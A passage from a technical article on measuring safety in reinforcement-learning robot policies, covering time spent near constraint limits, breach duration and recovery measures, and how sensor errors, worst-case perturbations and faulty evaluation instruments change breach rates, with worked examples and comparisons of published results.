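2. Count an entry wherever $b_t=1$ and $b_{t-1}=0$. An episode that starts in the band has an entry at its first step, so set $b_{-1}=0$.
3. For each entry, count the steps until $b_t$ returns to zero. This is the length of the stay.
4. Calculate

$$\text{share of steps}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t b_t,\qquad E=\sum_t b_t(1-b_{t-1}),\qquad \text{mean dwell time}=\frac{\Delta t}{E}\sum_t b_t ,$$

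where $E$ is the number of entries. The fourth number is the longest stay from step 3.

Suppose the threshold is 0.10 m, the robot acts ten times a second, and the log contains margins of 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.09, 0.14, 0.20, 0.09, 0.11, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.15 m. The robot enters the band three times, for three steps, one step and two steps. It spends half of its steps there. The mean dwell time is 0.2 seconds and the longest is 0.3 seconds.

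The share of steps can hide large differences. Here are two invented episodes of 1,000 steps:

| | Robot that dips in and out | Robot that stays |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps in the band | 4% | 4% |
| Entries | 40 | 1 |
| Mean dwell time | 1 step | 40 steps |
| Longest stay | 1 step | 40 steps |

The robot with forty entries may be overcorrecting, steering toward the wall and then away from it, so an engineer would check its steering. The other robot is probably driving along the wall, so the engineer would check its route instead. Mean dwell time can also be misleading. If one episode contained all forty short entries and the long stay, the mean would be just under two steps, even though the long stay made up half of the time in the band.

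Forty short entries can also be an artefact. If a robot drives 10 cm from the limit and its margin flickers between 9.9 and 10.1 cm, the procedure splits one long stay into many short ones. The evaluator can prevent this by ending a stay only when the margin rises above a slightly higher value, such as 12 cm. Huang and colleagues similarly use short persistence windows in their robot-arm benchmark to suppress momentary noise from the simulator. If the episode ends during a stay, the stay's full length is unknown, so the evaluator should report the observed time as a minimum. It also helps to record whether each stay ended in a retreat or a breach.

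Papers on robot crowd navigation already report some of these numbers. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (2022) uses an intrusion time ratio, the share of steps at which the robot is in the way of where someone will actually be within the next five steps. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) reports a similar ratio. A robot can lower this ratio by moving slowly, without giving anyone more room, because 20 intruding steps are 20 per cent of a 100-step episode but only 5 per cent of a 400-step one. *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (2025) separately reports the share of people who enter a given zone around the robot and the share of time they spend there. A person who enters five times still counts once, so these two figures don't give the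 dwell time per entry.

### What a longer stay adds to the risk

Suppose that at each step in the band there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a disturbance, such as a bump or a slipping wheel, pushes the robot over the limit. If the steps are independent, the probability of a breach during $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n ,$$

which is about 0.4 per cent for 4 steps and 3.9 per cent for 40.

This calculation depends only on the total number of steps, so it gives the same 3.9 per cent for one forty-step stay as for forty one-step entries. When disturbances are correlated, the length of each visit also matters. Suppose they come in bursts of 20 steps, and the probability that a burst is under way at any given step is still 0.1 per cent. One forty-step stay is exposed to any burst that starts during it or in the 19 steps before it, which gives 59 possible starting points, while forty one-step visits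 spaced 25 steps apart have 800.

A disturbance may also take time to cause a breach. Suppose a slow sideways push has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting at each step the robot spends in the band, stops if the robot leaves the band, and takes ten steps to carry it over the limit. The one-step visits can no longer cause a breach, because the robot leaves the band before the push can carry it that far.

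| Disturbance | Forty one-step entries | One forty-step stay |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at each step | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Bursts of 20 steps | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Slow push that needs ten steps | 0% | 3.1% |

An evaluator therefore can't tell from the dwell times alone which robot is safer. When disturbances come in bursts, the expected number of disturbed steps is still 0.04 per episode for both robots, but for the robot that stays, these steps fall in far fewer episodes, with an average of about 14 in each affected episode.

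The chance of a breach at each step also depends on how the policy behaves near the limit. A robot that crosses the band quickly, in 4 steps with a 0.5 per cent chance of a breach at each, has a total risk of 2.0 per cent. A robot that slows down and takes 40 steps, with a 0.02 per cent chance at each, has a total risk of 0.8 per cent, even though it spends ten times as long in the band.

Policy B is an extreme case. Suppose its 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps included 1,050 entries into the band and 42,000 steps there, or 40 steps per entry. Its breach probability is only about 0.003 per cent per episode, or less than one in a million per step in the band. Assuming a chance of 0.1 per cent per step would have made the estimate over a thousand times too high. It is better to measure the chance by restarting a simulator from logged states, adding realistic disturbances and counting the breaches.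 If $q(s_t)$ is the resulting chance at each step and the disturbances are independent, the probability of a breach during the episode is $1-\prod_t(1-q(s_t))$, with the product taken over the steps in the band.

Without a simulator, the evaluator can at least give more weight to steps deep in the band. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, describes two measures of this kind for time to collision. One is the time spent at or below a target value, and the other weights that time by the distance below the target. The review recommends the idea for any quantity with a target value. For a margin, the weighted version is

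$$\Delta t\sum_t b_t\,(h-m_t) .$$

Integrating the shortfall below a 10 cm threshold over time gives 4 cm·s for four seconds at a margin of 9 cm and 36 cm·s for four seconds at 1 cm. But 36 seconds at 9 cm also gives 36 cm·s, so the results should report the smallest margin separately.

### How long a breach lasts

If step 1 marks the steps with $m_t\le0$, the same procedure gives the share of steps in breach, the number of breaches, and their mean and longest durations.

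*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures breaches of a blood lactate limit of 4 mmol/L in simulated patients. It reports the percentage of time below the limit, the time at or above it, the highest level, and the area between the lactate curve and the limit during a breach. A patient at 5 mmol/L for six hours and one at 10 mmol/L for one hour both have an excess area of 6 mmol·h/L, but they differ in highest level and time above the limit. Policies in this benchmark can intervene at different times, so it evaluates them all on a common grid of physical time. If it counted decisions instead, a policy that acted more often could appear to have longer breaches.

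The duration of a breach is more useful for some constraints than for others. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tests robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. When a robot pressed too hard, the longest breach in an episode typically lasted one to four control steps, or 50 to 200 milliseconds. When it pushed a bystander object more than 5 mm out of place, the longest breach typically lasted 42 to 47 steps, or more than two seconds. An excessive force usually ends by itself, so its size is more informative than its duration. A displaced object usually stays where it is, so the length of the breach partly depends on how early in the episode the push came. In a 200-step episode, a push at step 10 would produce a breach of about 190 steps, while an identical push at step 150 would produce one of about 50.

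Many short breaches in quick succession can be as worrying as one long one, and the longest single breach would miss them. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest violation rate in any window of $W$ steps,

$$\text{PeakRisk}=\max_t\ \frac1W\sum_{k=t-W+1}^{t} v_k ,$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if step $k$ is in breach, and $W$ is usually 1,000. Forty unsafe steps in 100,000 are 0.04 per cent overall. If they are evenly spaced, no window has a rate above 0.1 per cent, but if they all fall in one window, the peak is 4 per cent. The paper studies surroundings that change abruptly, so it also compares the violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after each change with the rate 3,000 to 5,000 steps after it. A large gap between them means that the policy breaks the constraint mostly while it is adapting.

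### The longest run of unsafe steps

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker propose a measure for the training phase called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). Let $D$ be a rollout, the batch of episodes that the algorithm collects before it next updates the policy. For each episode $\tau$ in the batch, let $d_\tau^{\max}$ be the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and $l_\tau$ the length of the episode. Then

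$$\mathrm{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau},\qquad \mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{MCC}_D\big].$$

Two example paths around a forbidden circle have a similar total cost, but the longest run of unsafe steps is 8 on one path and 3 on the other. In an episode of 50 steps, the ratios of longest run to episode length would be 0.16 and 0.06.

Eckel and colleagues compared five algorithms on four versions of this circle task, which they call Circle2D, and on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They calculated EMCC separately for each third of training and averaged only the highest tenth of the MCC values. Two of their comparisons show how it can disagree with the cost rate:

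| Task | Algorithm | Episodes per rollout | Cost rate | EMCC in last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, level 3 | CPO | 10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Circle2D, level 3 | WCSAC | 1 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| SafetyPointCircle1 | TRPO-Lag | 20 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| SafetyPointCircle1 | SAC-Lag | 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

A Circle2D episode lasts at most 50 steps, so in a full-length episode a value of 0.20 means 10 unsafe steps in a row and 0.50 means 25. On SafetyPointCircle1, the algorithm with twice the cost rate had much shorter runs of unsafe steps.

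The third column matters because MCC is a maximum over the batch, and a larger batch is more likely to contain a bad episode. Suppose that 1 per cent of episodes have a ratio of 0.5 and the rest have 0.1. The highest tenth of values then averages 0.14 with one episode per rollout and 0.48 with ten, although the policy behaves the same. This effect of batch size strengthens the result for CPO, which had shorter runs despite the larger batch, but weakens the comparison between TRPO-Lag and SAC-Lag, where it may explain some of the gap.

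All these values are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, and Eckel and colleagues give no intervals for EMCC. Three runs are too few to rank algorithms with similar values, and even the large differences need to be replicated.

A low EMCC does not mean that a policy is safe. On three of the four circle tasks, TRPO-Lag ignored the constraint and drove straight through the forbidden zone. Its final policies had a mean cost of 9 or slightly more, against a limit of 5. But nine unsafe steps out of 50 give a ratio of only 0.18, and TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC late in training on all three tasks. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the expected cost, which shows that these policies exceed the limit.

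Dividing the longest breach by episode length is meant to keep a policy from looking safer because its episodes end early, but an 8-step breach then scores 0.8 in a 10-step episode and 0.008 in a 1,000-step one. For a finished policy, an evaluator should also report the longest breach in seconds, measured over many episodes of that policy.

### Recovery counted in training epochs

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) introduces two measures, violation frequency and time to safety, which describe a policy during training rather than in operation. An epoch is a block of 20,000 training steps, and it counts as a violation if the mean episode cost during it exceeds the limit. Violation frequency is the share of epochs after the first 30 per cent of training that are violations. If a violation starts at epoch $s$ and the mean cost is back within the limit at epoch $e$, the time to safety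 is $e-s$ epochs.

The algorithm CSPO adds a correction to a Lagrangian method whenever the cost exceeds the limit, and scales it by how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy. Over five training runs on PointGoal, a navigation task, CSPO had a mean time to safety of 3.1 epochs (about 62,000 training steps), compared with 7.1 epochs (about 142,000 steps) for the Lagrangian method PPO-Lag. CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks, and another algorithm, APPO, was faster on the other three. Frequent violations and slow recovery don't always go together. On PointButton, CSPO had more violations than PPO-Lag (104 against 83) but recovered sooner, in 3.7 epochs against 5.1.

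Tomilin and colleagues add up how far the cost exceeds the limit throughout training. The P3O algorithm learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks but had the highest cumulative violation on seven.

These measures matter to anyone who trains a policy on a real machine. They do not show how quickly a finished policy leaves a forbidden zone, because even a "safe" epoch can contain long breaches. For a deployed policy, the equivalent measure is the time from the step at which the margin falls to zero until it is positive again, which the procedure for breaches already gives.

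### Necessary and avoidable time

Some tasks can only be done near the limit. Suppose a round robot with a radius of 0.15 m must stay at least 0.30 m from any wall and pass through a straight passage 1 m wide. Even in the middle, its margin is only $0.50-0.15-0.30=0.05$ m, so with a threshold of 0.10 m, every policy that completes the task enters the band. If the passage is 2 m long and the robot moves at 1 m/s or less, with ten time steps a second, it must spend at least 20 steps there. In Circle2D, the reward is highest at the centre of the forbidden circle, and Eckel and colleagues describe the policy closest to the optimum as one that walks along the safe boundary.

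The limit may also include a safety allowance. If the danger is contact and the designer chose 30 cm to cover braking and measurement error, a robot with a margin of 5 cm is still 35 cm from the wall. Treating its time there as a fault would count the same uncertainty twice. The evaluator still has to find out what the allowance covers, because 30 cm chosen for braking on a dry floor may not be enough on a wet one.

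An evaluator can separate necessary from avoidable time in the band by running a reference controller from the same starting positions and comparing its time there with the policy's. The reference might be a hand-written controller that stays as far from walls as the task allows. It must finish the task about as well as the policy, because a robot that never enters the passage spends no time in the band. If the policy spends 120 steps per episode in the band and the reference spends 30, at least 90 of the policy's steps there were avoidable. If both spend 120, the comparison doesn't show whether any of that time was avoidable, because a better controller might need fewer steps.

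*Adaptive Social Force Window Planner with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a planner that uses reinforcement learning with the same kind of planner without it, measuring the percentage of time a robot spends in people's intimate, personal and social space in ten scenarios. The learned version took more risks but kept comparable distances from people. A conventional planner that ignores people often drove aggressively but sometimes intruded only briefly, so a short dwell time did not indicate considerate driving.

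If policy A completes the same task as policy B, A can serve as the reference. A almost never enters the band, so nearly all of the 42 steps per episode that B spends there are avoidable. Whether they are worth avoiding depends on how much longer A's route is.

Where no reference exists, the designer can train the policy again under a tighter limit. Moving the hazard's edge out by 10 cm would close the passage in the example, so it is better to charge a cost of 1 for each step in the band and lower the permitted average in stages, while the original constraint stays in force. Belouadah and colleagues trained CSPO under several cost limits on PointGoal and found that it adapted to each, although they studied ordinary unsafe steps rather than time near the limit. With invented figures, the result for the robot in the passage might look like this:

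| Limit on steps in the band | Measured mean | Task success | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 99% | 100 |
| 60 | 58 | 99% | 99 |
| 25 | 24 | 98% | 97 |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 45 |

The policy can cut its time in the band from 120 steps to 24 and lose 3 per cent of its return. Below 20 steps, it can comply only by staying out of the passage in some episodes, and its success rate falls sharply. Each row needs several training runs, because two policies trained under the same limit can also differ in how long they stay near it.

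## When the policy acts on wrong measurements

Policies A and B have so far received exact readings of their distance from the wall. Real policies depend on sensors, and a wrong reading changes what the policy does. If B's range sensor reads 5 cm too long, a robot that would normally pass 8 cm from the limit passes only 3 cm from it, while its own log still shows 8 cm. (An error in the evaluator's instrument is a different problem, because it changes the record but not the robot's path.)

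### Error-response curves

To test how much error a policy can withstand, an evaluator keeps the trained policy fixed and alters only the observations it receives. The simulator still moves the robot from its true position, and the evaluator records the true cost and margin. The evaluator repeats the trials from the same starting positions at several error sizes, then plots breach probability against error size to get an error-response curve.

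For A and B the curve follows from a short calculation. Suppose the position error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, stays constant within an episode, and shifts the true margin one for one. If a policy's smallest margin has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ when the readings are exact, then

$$\Pr(\text{breach})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\right),$$

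where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With $\sigma=0.05$ m, the standard deviation of B's smallest margin grows from 0.02 m to 0.054 m. Its mean of 0.08 m is then only 1.49 standard deviations above zero, and B breaches in about 7 per cent of episodes. A's mean is still 4.24 standard deviations above zero.

| Standard deviation of the error | Policy A breaches | Policy B breaches |
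|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.00003% | 0.003% |
| 1 cm | 0.00004% | 0.02% |
| 2 cm | 0.00006% | 0.2% |
| 5 cm | 0.001% | 7% |
| 10 cm | 0.09% | 22% |
| 20 cm | 3% | 35% |

With an error of 5 cm, 1,000 episodes of B should contain about 69 breaches, so a few hundred episodes at this error size would be enough to tell apart two policies that tied on the original count. The ratio of their breach probabilities depends heavily on the error size. B is about 100 times as likely as A to breach with exact readings, 6,000 times as likely at 5 cm and 11 times as likely at 20 cm.

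An error that stays constant within an episode is a reasonable model for a badly calibrated sensor or a misplaced wall on the robot's map. *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a policy to steer an uncrewed boat, makes the milder assumption that the pattern of sensor noise stays the same throughout an episode, while individual errors can vary from step to step. The pattern stays the same because the noise depends on weather, light and sea state, which change slowly.

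### Noise, bias, delay and worst-case error

An "error of 5 cm" can mean several things, some much more dangerous than others. The table applies some of these meanings to A and B, again assuming that an error changes the true margin by the same amount.

| Error | Policy A breaches | Policy B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| New random error at each step, standard deviation 5 cm, averaged over 25 readings | 0.00004% | 0.02% |
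| Constant in each episode, anywhere between −5 and +5 cm with equal probability | 0.0001% | 0.6% |
| Always reads 5 cm too long | 0.0006% | 7% |
| Readings 0.1 seconds old, robot approaching at 0.5 m/s | 0.0006% | 7% |
| Readings 0.1 seconds old, robot approaching at 1 m/s | 0.009% | 84% |

Random noise does little harm if it averages out. When the robot's closest distance depends on the mean of 25 independent readings, the error in that mean has a standard deviation of only $5/\sqrt{25}=1$ cm. This applies to a single close approach. A robot that follows a wall for a minute depends on many such averages, and one of them may have an unusually large error.

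A constant bias doesn't average out, and its effect on safety depends on its direction. A sensor that reads 5 cm too short makes B safer, because the robot keeps further away than it needs to. The evaluator should test both directions and report them separately, since pooling the results would halve the apparent breach rate of a sensor that always reads too long.

The distance error caused by delay depends on how fast the robot approaches the wall. A reading that is 0.1 seconds old is wrong by 5 cm at 0.5 m/s, by 10 cm at 1 m/s, and not at all if the robot drives parallel to the wall. Delay can also make the robot overcorrect, because it keeps steering away from a wall it has already left. The one-for-one calculation ignores overcorrection, so delay needs to be tested in the simulator.

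For worst-case error, the evaluator sets a bound on the error and assumes that every reading contains the most harmful error within that bound. In this simple example, that error makes the reading 5 cm too long, so the result is the same as for the constant bias. But a neural network may have dozens of inputs, and a harmful combination of small errors in all of them can be much worse than a constant bias in one.

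### Near-collisions between drones

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) measured an error-response curve in simulated air traffic. They tested a learned policy that keeps small delivery drones apart by adjusting their speed, which they had trained with accurate satellite positions. A near mid-air collision occurs when two drones come within 100 m of each other. They ran 100 episodes at each level of error, with about 65 drones per episode. At the highest level, the errors could change each position coordinate by up to 60 m and each speed by up to 2 m/s, always in the direction that hid the danger.

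| Error level | Largest error in each position coordinate | Near mid-air collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 15 m | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 30 m | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 45 m | 0.23 |
| 1.00 | 60 m | 0.67 |

The dip at 45 m is probably chance, because it is a difference between 31 and 23 events in 100 episodes. The jump from 2 events to 19 at the smallest error is too large to be chance. Errors of 15 m can matter even though the average closest distance between drones was about 250 m, because the near-collisions come from the few encounters that were already close.

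The test can also reveal a safeguard's drawbacks. Zongo and Wei changed the policy's input so that every drone appeared in the most dangerous position consistent with an assumed error. This cut near-collisions from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02. With accurate positions, however, near-collisions rose from 2 to 8 in 100 episodes. Those numbers are small, and the increase could be chance, but testing the safeguard only with errors present would have missed it. The safeguard also gave little protection when the real errors exceeded the assumed one.

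### Worst-case errors in six robot tasks

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of how observation errors affect constraint satisfaction in safe reinforcement learning. They used a simulated car, drone and ant-like walking robot, each with two tasks. In the Run task, the robot is rewarded for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost if it crosses them or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle task, it is rewarded for moving around a circle but must stay inside a region narrower than the circle. They trained each method with five random seeds and evaluated every policy for 50 episodes under each type of error.

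The size of an error in these tests is the largest change to any one number in the observation. The observation mixes positions, speeds and other quantities, so a size of 0.05 does not generally mean 5 cm. The results for the car's Run task at an error size of 0.05 were as follows.

| Errors during training | Reward without error | Cost without error | Reward under worst-case error | Cost under worst-case error |
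|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 561 | 0.16 | 625 | 184 |
| Random noise | 557 | 0 | 583–584 | 184 |
| Worst-case | 498–506 | 0 | 549–553 | 0–0.04 |

A policy that had almost never violated its constraint began to violate it for much of the episode, and its reward rose by 11 per cent. Violations and reward rose together because the car earns more reward by driving faster than the speed limit allows. In general, a policy that earns more reward than the best compliant policy must be breaking the constraint. Someone who monitored only the reward would have thought the car was doing better.

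In the car's Circle task, training with random noise did not protect policies against worst-case error. Their costs were higher than those of ordinary policies under both kinds of worst-case error that Liu and colleagues tried, at 71 compared with 39 for the first and 95 compared with 89 for the second. A policy can learn to average out random errors without learning what to do when all its inputs are wrong in the same harmful way.

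Adversarial training, which exposes the policy to worst-case errors while it learns, worked much better but reduced the reward. The car lost about 10 per cent of its reward in the Run task and about 40 per cent in the Circle task, and the drone lost about half. Some risk remained. In the drone's Run task, one adversarially trained version still had a mean cost of 13 under worst-case error, compared with 79 for the ordinary policy.

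The experiments also showed that errors that lower reward don't necessarily raise cost much. An older test, designed for ordinary reinforcement learning, uses errors that change the policy's actions as much as possible. These errors lowered reward but often kept the robot away from the risky region, and in one task they caused less cost than random noise. Even a version adapted to safety raised the cost in the car's Run task to only 3.7, so an evaluator who used only these tests would have missed the cost of 184.

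### What limits the damage from one wrong reading

Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the extra cost that a single wrong observation can cause. Suppose the policy misreads the state $s$ once and sees every later state correctly. The increase in expected total cost is then at most

$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\epsilon$ is the largest possible error in the observation.
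- $L$ measures how abruptly the policy changes its behaviour. An error of size $\epsilon$ can move at most a share $L\epsilon$ of the policy's probability from some actions to others.
- $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step.
- $C_m$ is the largest cost that one step can incur.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The proof multiplies the most that the policy's action probabilities can change by the most that any action could cost. The factor of 2 appears because summing the absolute changes over all actions counts any probability that moves twice, once for the action that loses it and once for the action that gains it. In the bracket, the first term is the most that an action could cost at the next step, and the second is the most that could follow.

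Liu and colleagues take the term with $p_s$ as a reason to keep a safe distance, because $p_s$ is zero when no single action can reach an unsafe state. This is good advice, but following it barely lowers the bound. With $L=1$ per metre, an error of 5 cm, $C_m=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $0.1\times(1+99)=10$ if some action is certain to lead to an unsafe state, and $0.1\times(0+99)=9.9$ if no action can lead to one at the next step. The second term dominates because it is calculated as if every later step might be unsafe, wherever the robot is.

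An intermediate line of the proof gives a more useful bound because it keeps the policy's actual expected future cost after each action, instead of replacing it with the largest possible one. If the robot is far from the hazard and its future cost is at most 0.01 whatever it does next, the bound falls from 9.9 to about 0.001. Distance lowers the bound this much because it gives the policy time to recover from a mistake.

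A further theorem covers errors at every step of an episode. With the same figures, and an unsafe state reachable from some state, it allows expected cost to increase by about 20,800, although the discounted total can never exceed 100. The error would have to be at most 0.05 mm to guarantee an increase of no more than about 1. Smoothness and small errors do protect against added cost, as the theorem implies, but the bound is far too loose for a compliance test. The theorem also does not apply to a deterministic policy whose action changes with the observation, because all the probability then moves from one action to another at once and no finite $L$ exists.

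A designer can enforce smoothness by adding random noise to each observation before it reaches the policy. If this noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 cm, an error of 1 cm can shift at most $2\Phi(0.1)-1\approx8$ per cent of the action probability, however abruptly the network's output changes. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses such noise to derive lower bounds on a policy's performance under bounded worst-case errors. Such a guarantee covers errors that nobody thought to test, but the policy always has to act on noisy observations.

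### The largest error a policy can tolerate

An engineer choosing a sensor can use the error-response curve to find how large the error can get before the policy becomes unacceptable. If A and B may breach in at most 1 per cent of episodes, the standard deviation of the error can be at most about 15 cm for A and 2.8 cm for B. The engineer can compare these limits directly with the sensor's specification, which isn't possible with the margin alone.

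*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) solves a version of this problem for tasks in which the policy cannot observe the full state and chooses its actions from the history of observations. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes such a task by giving the probability of each observation in each state. Kraske and colleagues let every observation probability differ from its assumed value by up to $\delta$, and look for the largest $\delta$ at which the policy's expected total reward cannot fall by more than a chosen amount.

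A larger $\delta$ allows every error that a smaller one does, and more, so the worst-case reward cannot increase as $\delta$ grows. The algorithm can therefore search for $\delta$ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. It first tests $\delta=0.5$, then 0.75 if the policy passed or 0.25 if it failed. Ten tests narrow $\delta$ to an interval about 0.001 wide.

The result depends on whether the errors must follow one fixed pattern. In the "sticky" version, the error probabilities depend only on the state and the action, while in the "non-sticky" version they can also depend on what has happened so far. Kraske and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rover that must either cross a sandy corridor or take a longer way round. It can cross sand whose grains are large and smooth or small and angular, but gets stuck in the other two combinations. It checks the size of the grains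 and then their texture.

Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover should go round it, and the size and texture readings can each be wrong with a probability of at most 20 per cent (an invented figure). One wrong reading sends the rover into the sand, where it gets stuck, but two wrong readings cancel out and it goes round. If both error rates are fixed at 20 per cent, the rover gets stuck with probability $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=32$ per cent. If the errors are non-sticky, the texture reading can always be correct when the size reading was wrong, so the errors never cancel out and the probability rises to $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times1=36$ per cent.

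A policy that passes the non-sticky test at a given $\delta$ therefore also passes the sticky one. This makes the non-sticky tolerance a safe estimate for a sensor with a constant fault, though it may be too pessimistic. It is also much faster to compute, because the time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas the time for the sticky version may grow exponentially. Kraske and colleagues tested their algorithms on problems with tens of thousands of states.

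The method sets a threshold on reward, but an evaluator can turn it into a threshold on the probability of a breach. If the only reward is $-1$ at the first breach and rewards are not discounted, the expected total reward equals minus that probability. A tolerance of $\delta=0.1$ is harder to interpret than one of 10 cm, because it refers to probabilities. The method also needs a finite list of states and observations, which a robot with a camera does not have unless someone first simplifies how its surroundings are represented.

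### Robots that passed the ordinary test

More recent experiments confirm that a policy's good record without measurement errors is little guide to how it behaves under worst-case errors. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot's policy took as input a compressed version of the camera image and the robot's measured motion, and the errors altered these inputs. Without errors, the robot never left the track in 20 segments. Random errors caused no exits in 5 segments, but worst-case errors of the same size caused exits in 17 out of 19. Five segments is a small sample, but at twice the error size, random errors again caused no exits in 9 segments, while worst-case errors caused an exit in each of 9.

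The method that caused the 17 exits had no access to the controller's internals, so keeping a network secret is not enough to protect it. The test at twice the error size did use the controller's network to find the worst-case errors.

In simulation, reward was again a poor indicator of constraint violations. In a driving task, Fan, Jiang and colleagues raised the mean cost from 0.01 to 11.93, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. Total cost could also be misleading. As errors grew in the drone's Circle task, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent. The total cost per episode fell because shorter episodes had fewer steps in which to incur it, even though the cost per step almost tripled, from 0.092 to 0.264. An error-response curve should therefore include the violation rate per step and the share of episodes that ended early.

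Policies that kept more margin did better. Some car policies drove more slowly than the standard one and earned 7 to 15 per cent less. They had zero cost at error sizes up to 0.10. At 0.20 their costs were 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the standard policy. They were also trained with a different algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, but it agrees with the simple calculation's prediction for A and B.

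Adversarial training gave less protection than the earlier results suggested. Fan, Jiang and colleagues tested the policies that Liu and colleagues had released, at an error size of 0.10. In the car's Circle task, the ordinary policy had a cost of 97, and the adversarially trained versions had costs of 65 and 67. In the drone's Run task, the adversarially trained versions did worse than the ordinary policy, with costs of 108 and 210 compared with 66. The size of the errors may partly explain this, since Liu and colleagues reported training the car at 0.05 and the drone at 0.025, and the errors in the new test were two to four times as large. Fan, Jiang and colleagues also tested only one policy for each combination of task and training method. Even so, these results are no reason to assume that protection learned at one error size extends to larger ones.

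### Matching the error to the claim

The right error model depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Errors to test |
|---|---|
| The policy copes with this sensor in normal use | Errors with the size, direction and duration that engineers measured on the sensor |
| The policy stays within its limit until the next calibration | The largest bias expected by then, in the direction that brings the robot closer |
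| The policy copes when the onboard computer is busy | The longest expected delay, at the highest approach speed |
| Nobody can cause a breach by tampering with the readings | The worst error within a bound that tampering cannot exceed |

Passing or failing one of these tests does not show whether the other claims are true. The wheeled robot's results with random errors are some evidence for the first claim but none for the last. A cost of 184 under worst-case error does not mean that the car will often break its constraint in ordinary use, because a faulty sensor does not produce the most harmful error at every step.

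Zongo and Wei argue for using worst-case errors even when tampering is unlikely, because they cover every milder error within the same bound. This is true of the actual worst case, but a search may not find it. In the car's Run task at size 0.05, the errors that Fan, Jiang and colleagues found raised the cost of one released policy to only 1.9, although Liu and colleagues had reported 184 for policies of the same kind. In the drone's Run task at 0.10, random noise caused a cost of 129, about twice as much as the supposedly worst-case errors did. Finding breaches proves that the policy is vulnerable, but finding none may only mean that the search was weak, so an evaluator should try several searches and always test random noise as well.

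The bound on measurement error needs as much justification as the search. Zongo and Wei allow errors in position and speed but assume that headings are exact, and they acknowledge that false headings could defeat their safeguard by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing. Kraske and colleagues exclude any observation that the original model treats as impossible in a given state. Some ordinary faults quickly exceed small bounds. If a robot drives towards a wall at 0.5 m/s and its range sensor freezes, the reading is wrong by a metre after two seconds. A test with a bound of 5 cm doesn't cover that error, so a frozen sensor needs a separate test.

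## When the breaches themselves are measured wrongly

Suppose policy B's own range sensor is exact, but the evaluator measures the robot's distance from the wall with an instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 5 cm. This error changes the robot's score but not how it drives.

If the error has mean zero and shifts all the readings in an episode by the same amount, B's smallest reading falls below zero in about 7 per cent of episodes. The arithmetic is the same as for an error of this size in the robot's own sensor, but in that case the breaches were real.

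| Where the 5 cm error occurs | Recorded breaches | Real breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's sensor; the evaluator's instrument is exact | 7% | 7% |
| Evaluator's instrument; the robot's sensor is exact | 7% | 0.003% |
| Robot's sensor; the evaluator relies on the robot's own log | 0.003% | 7% |

The last row is the dangerous one, because the robot steers by the wrong readings and is then evaluated on those same readings. In the second row, nearly all the recorded breaches are false, and an engineer who retrained B to get rid of them would be changing B when the fault is in the instrument. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs a second instrument that is independent of the robot and much more accurate than the first.

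Errors that vary from one reading to the next can distort the record even more. Suppose B spends 40 steps at a true margin of 8 cm, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that at least one reading falls below zero is $1-\Phi(1.6)^{40}$, or about 90 per cent, and the recorded minimum is the reading with the largest downward error. Averaging neighbouring readings reduces the problem, but it can also smooth away a real breach that lasts only a few steps.

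### Guard bands

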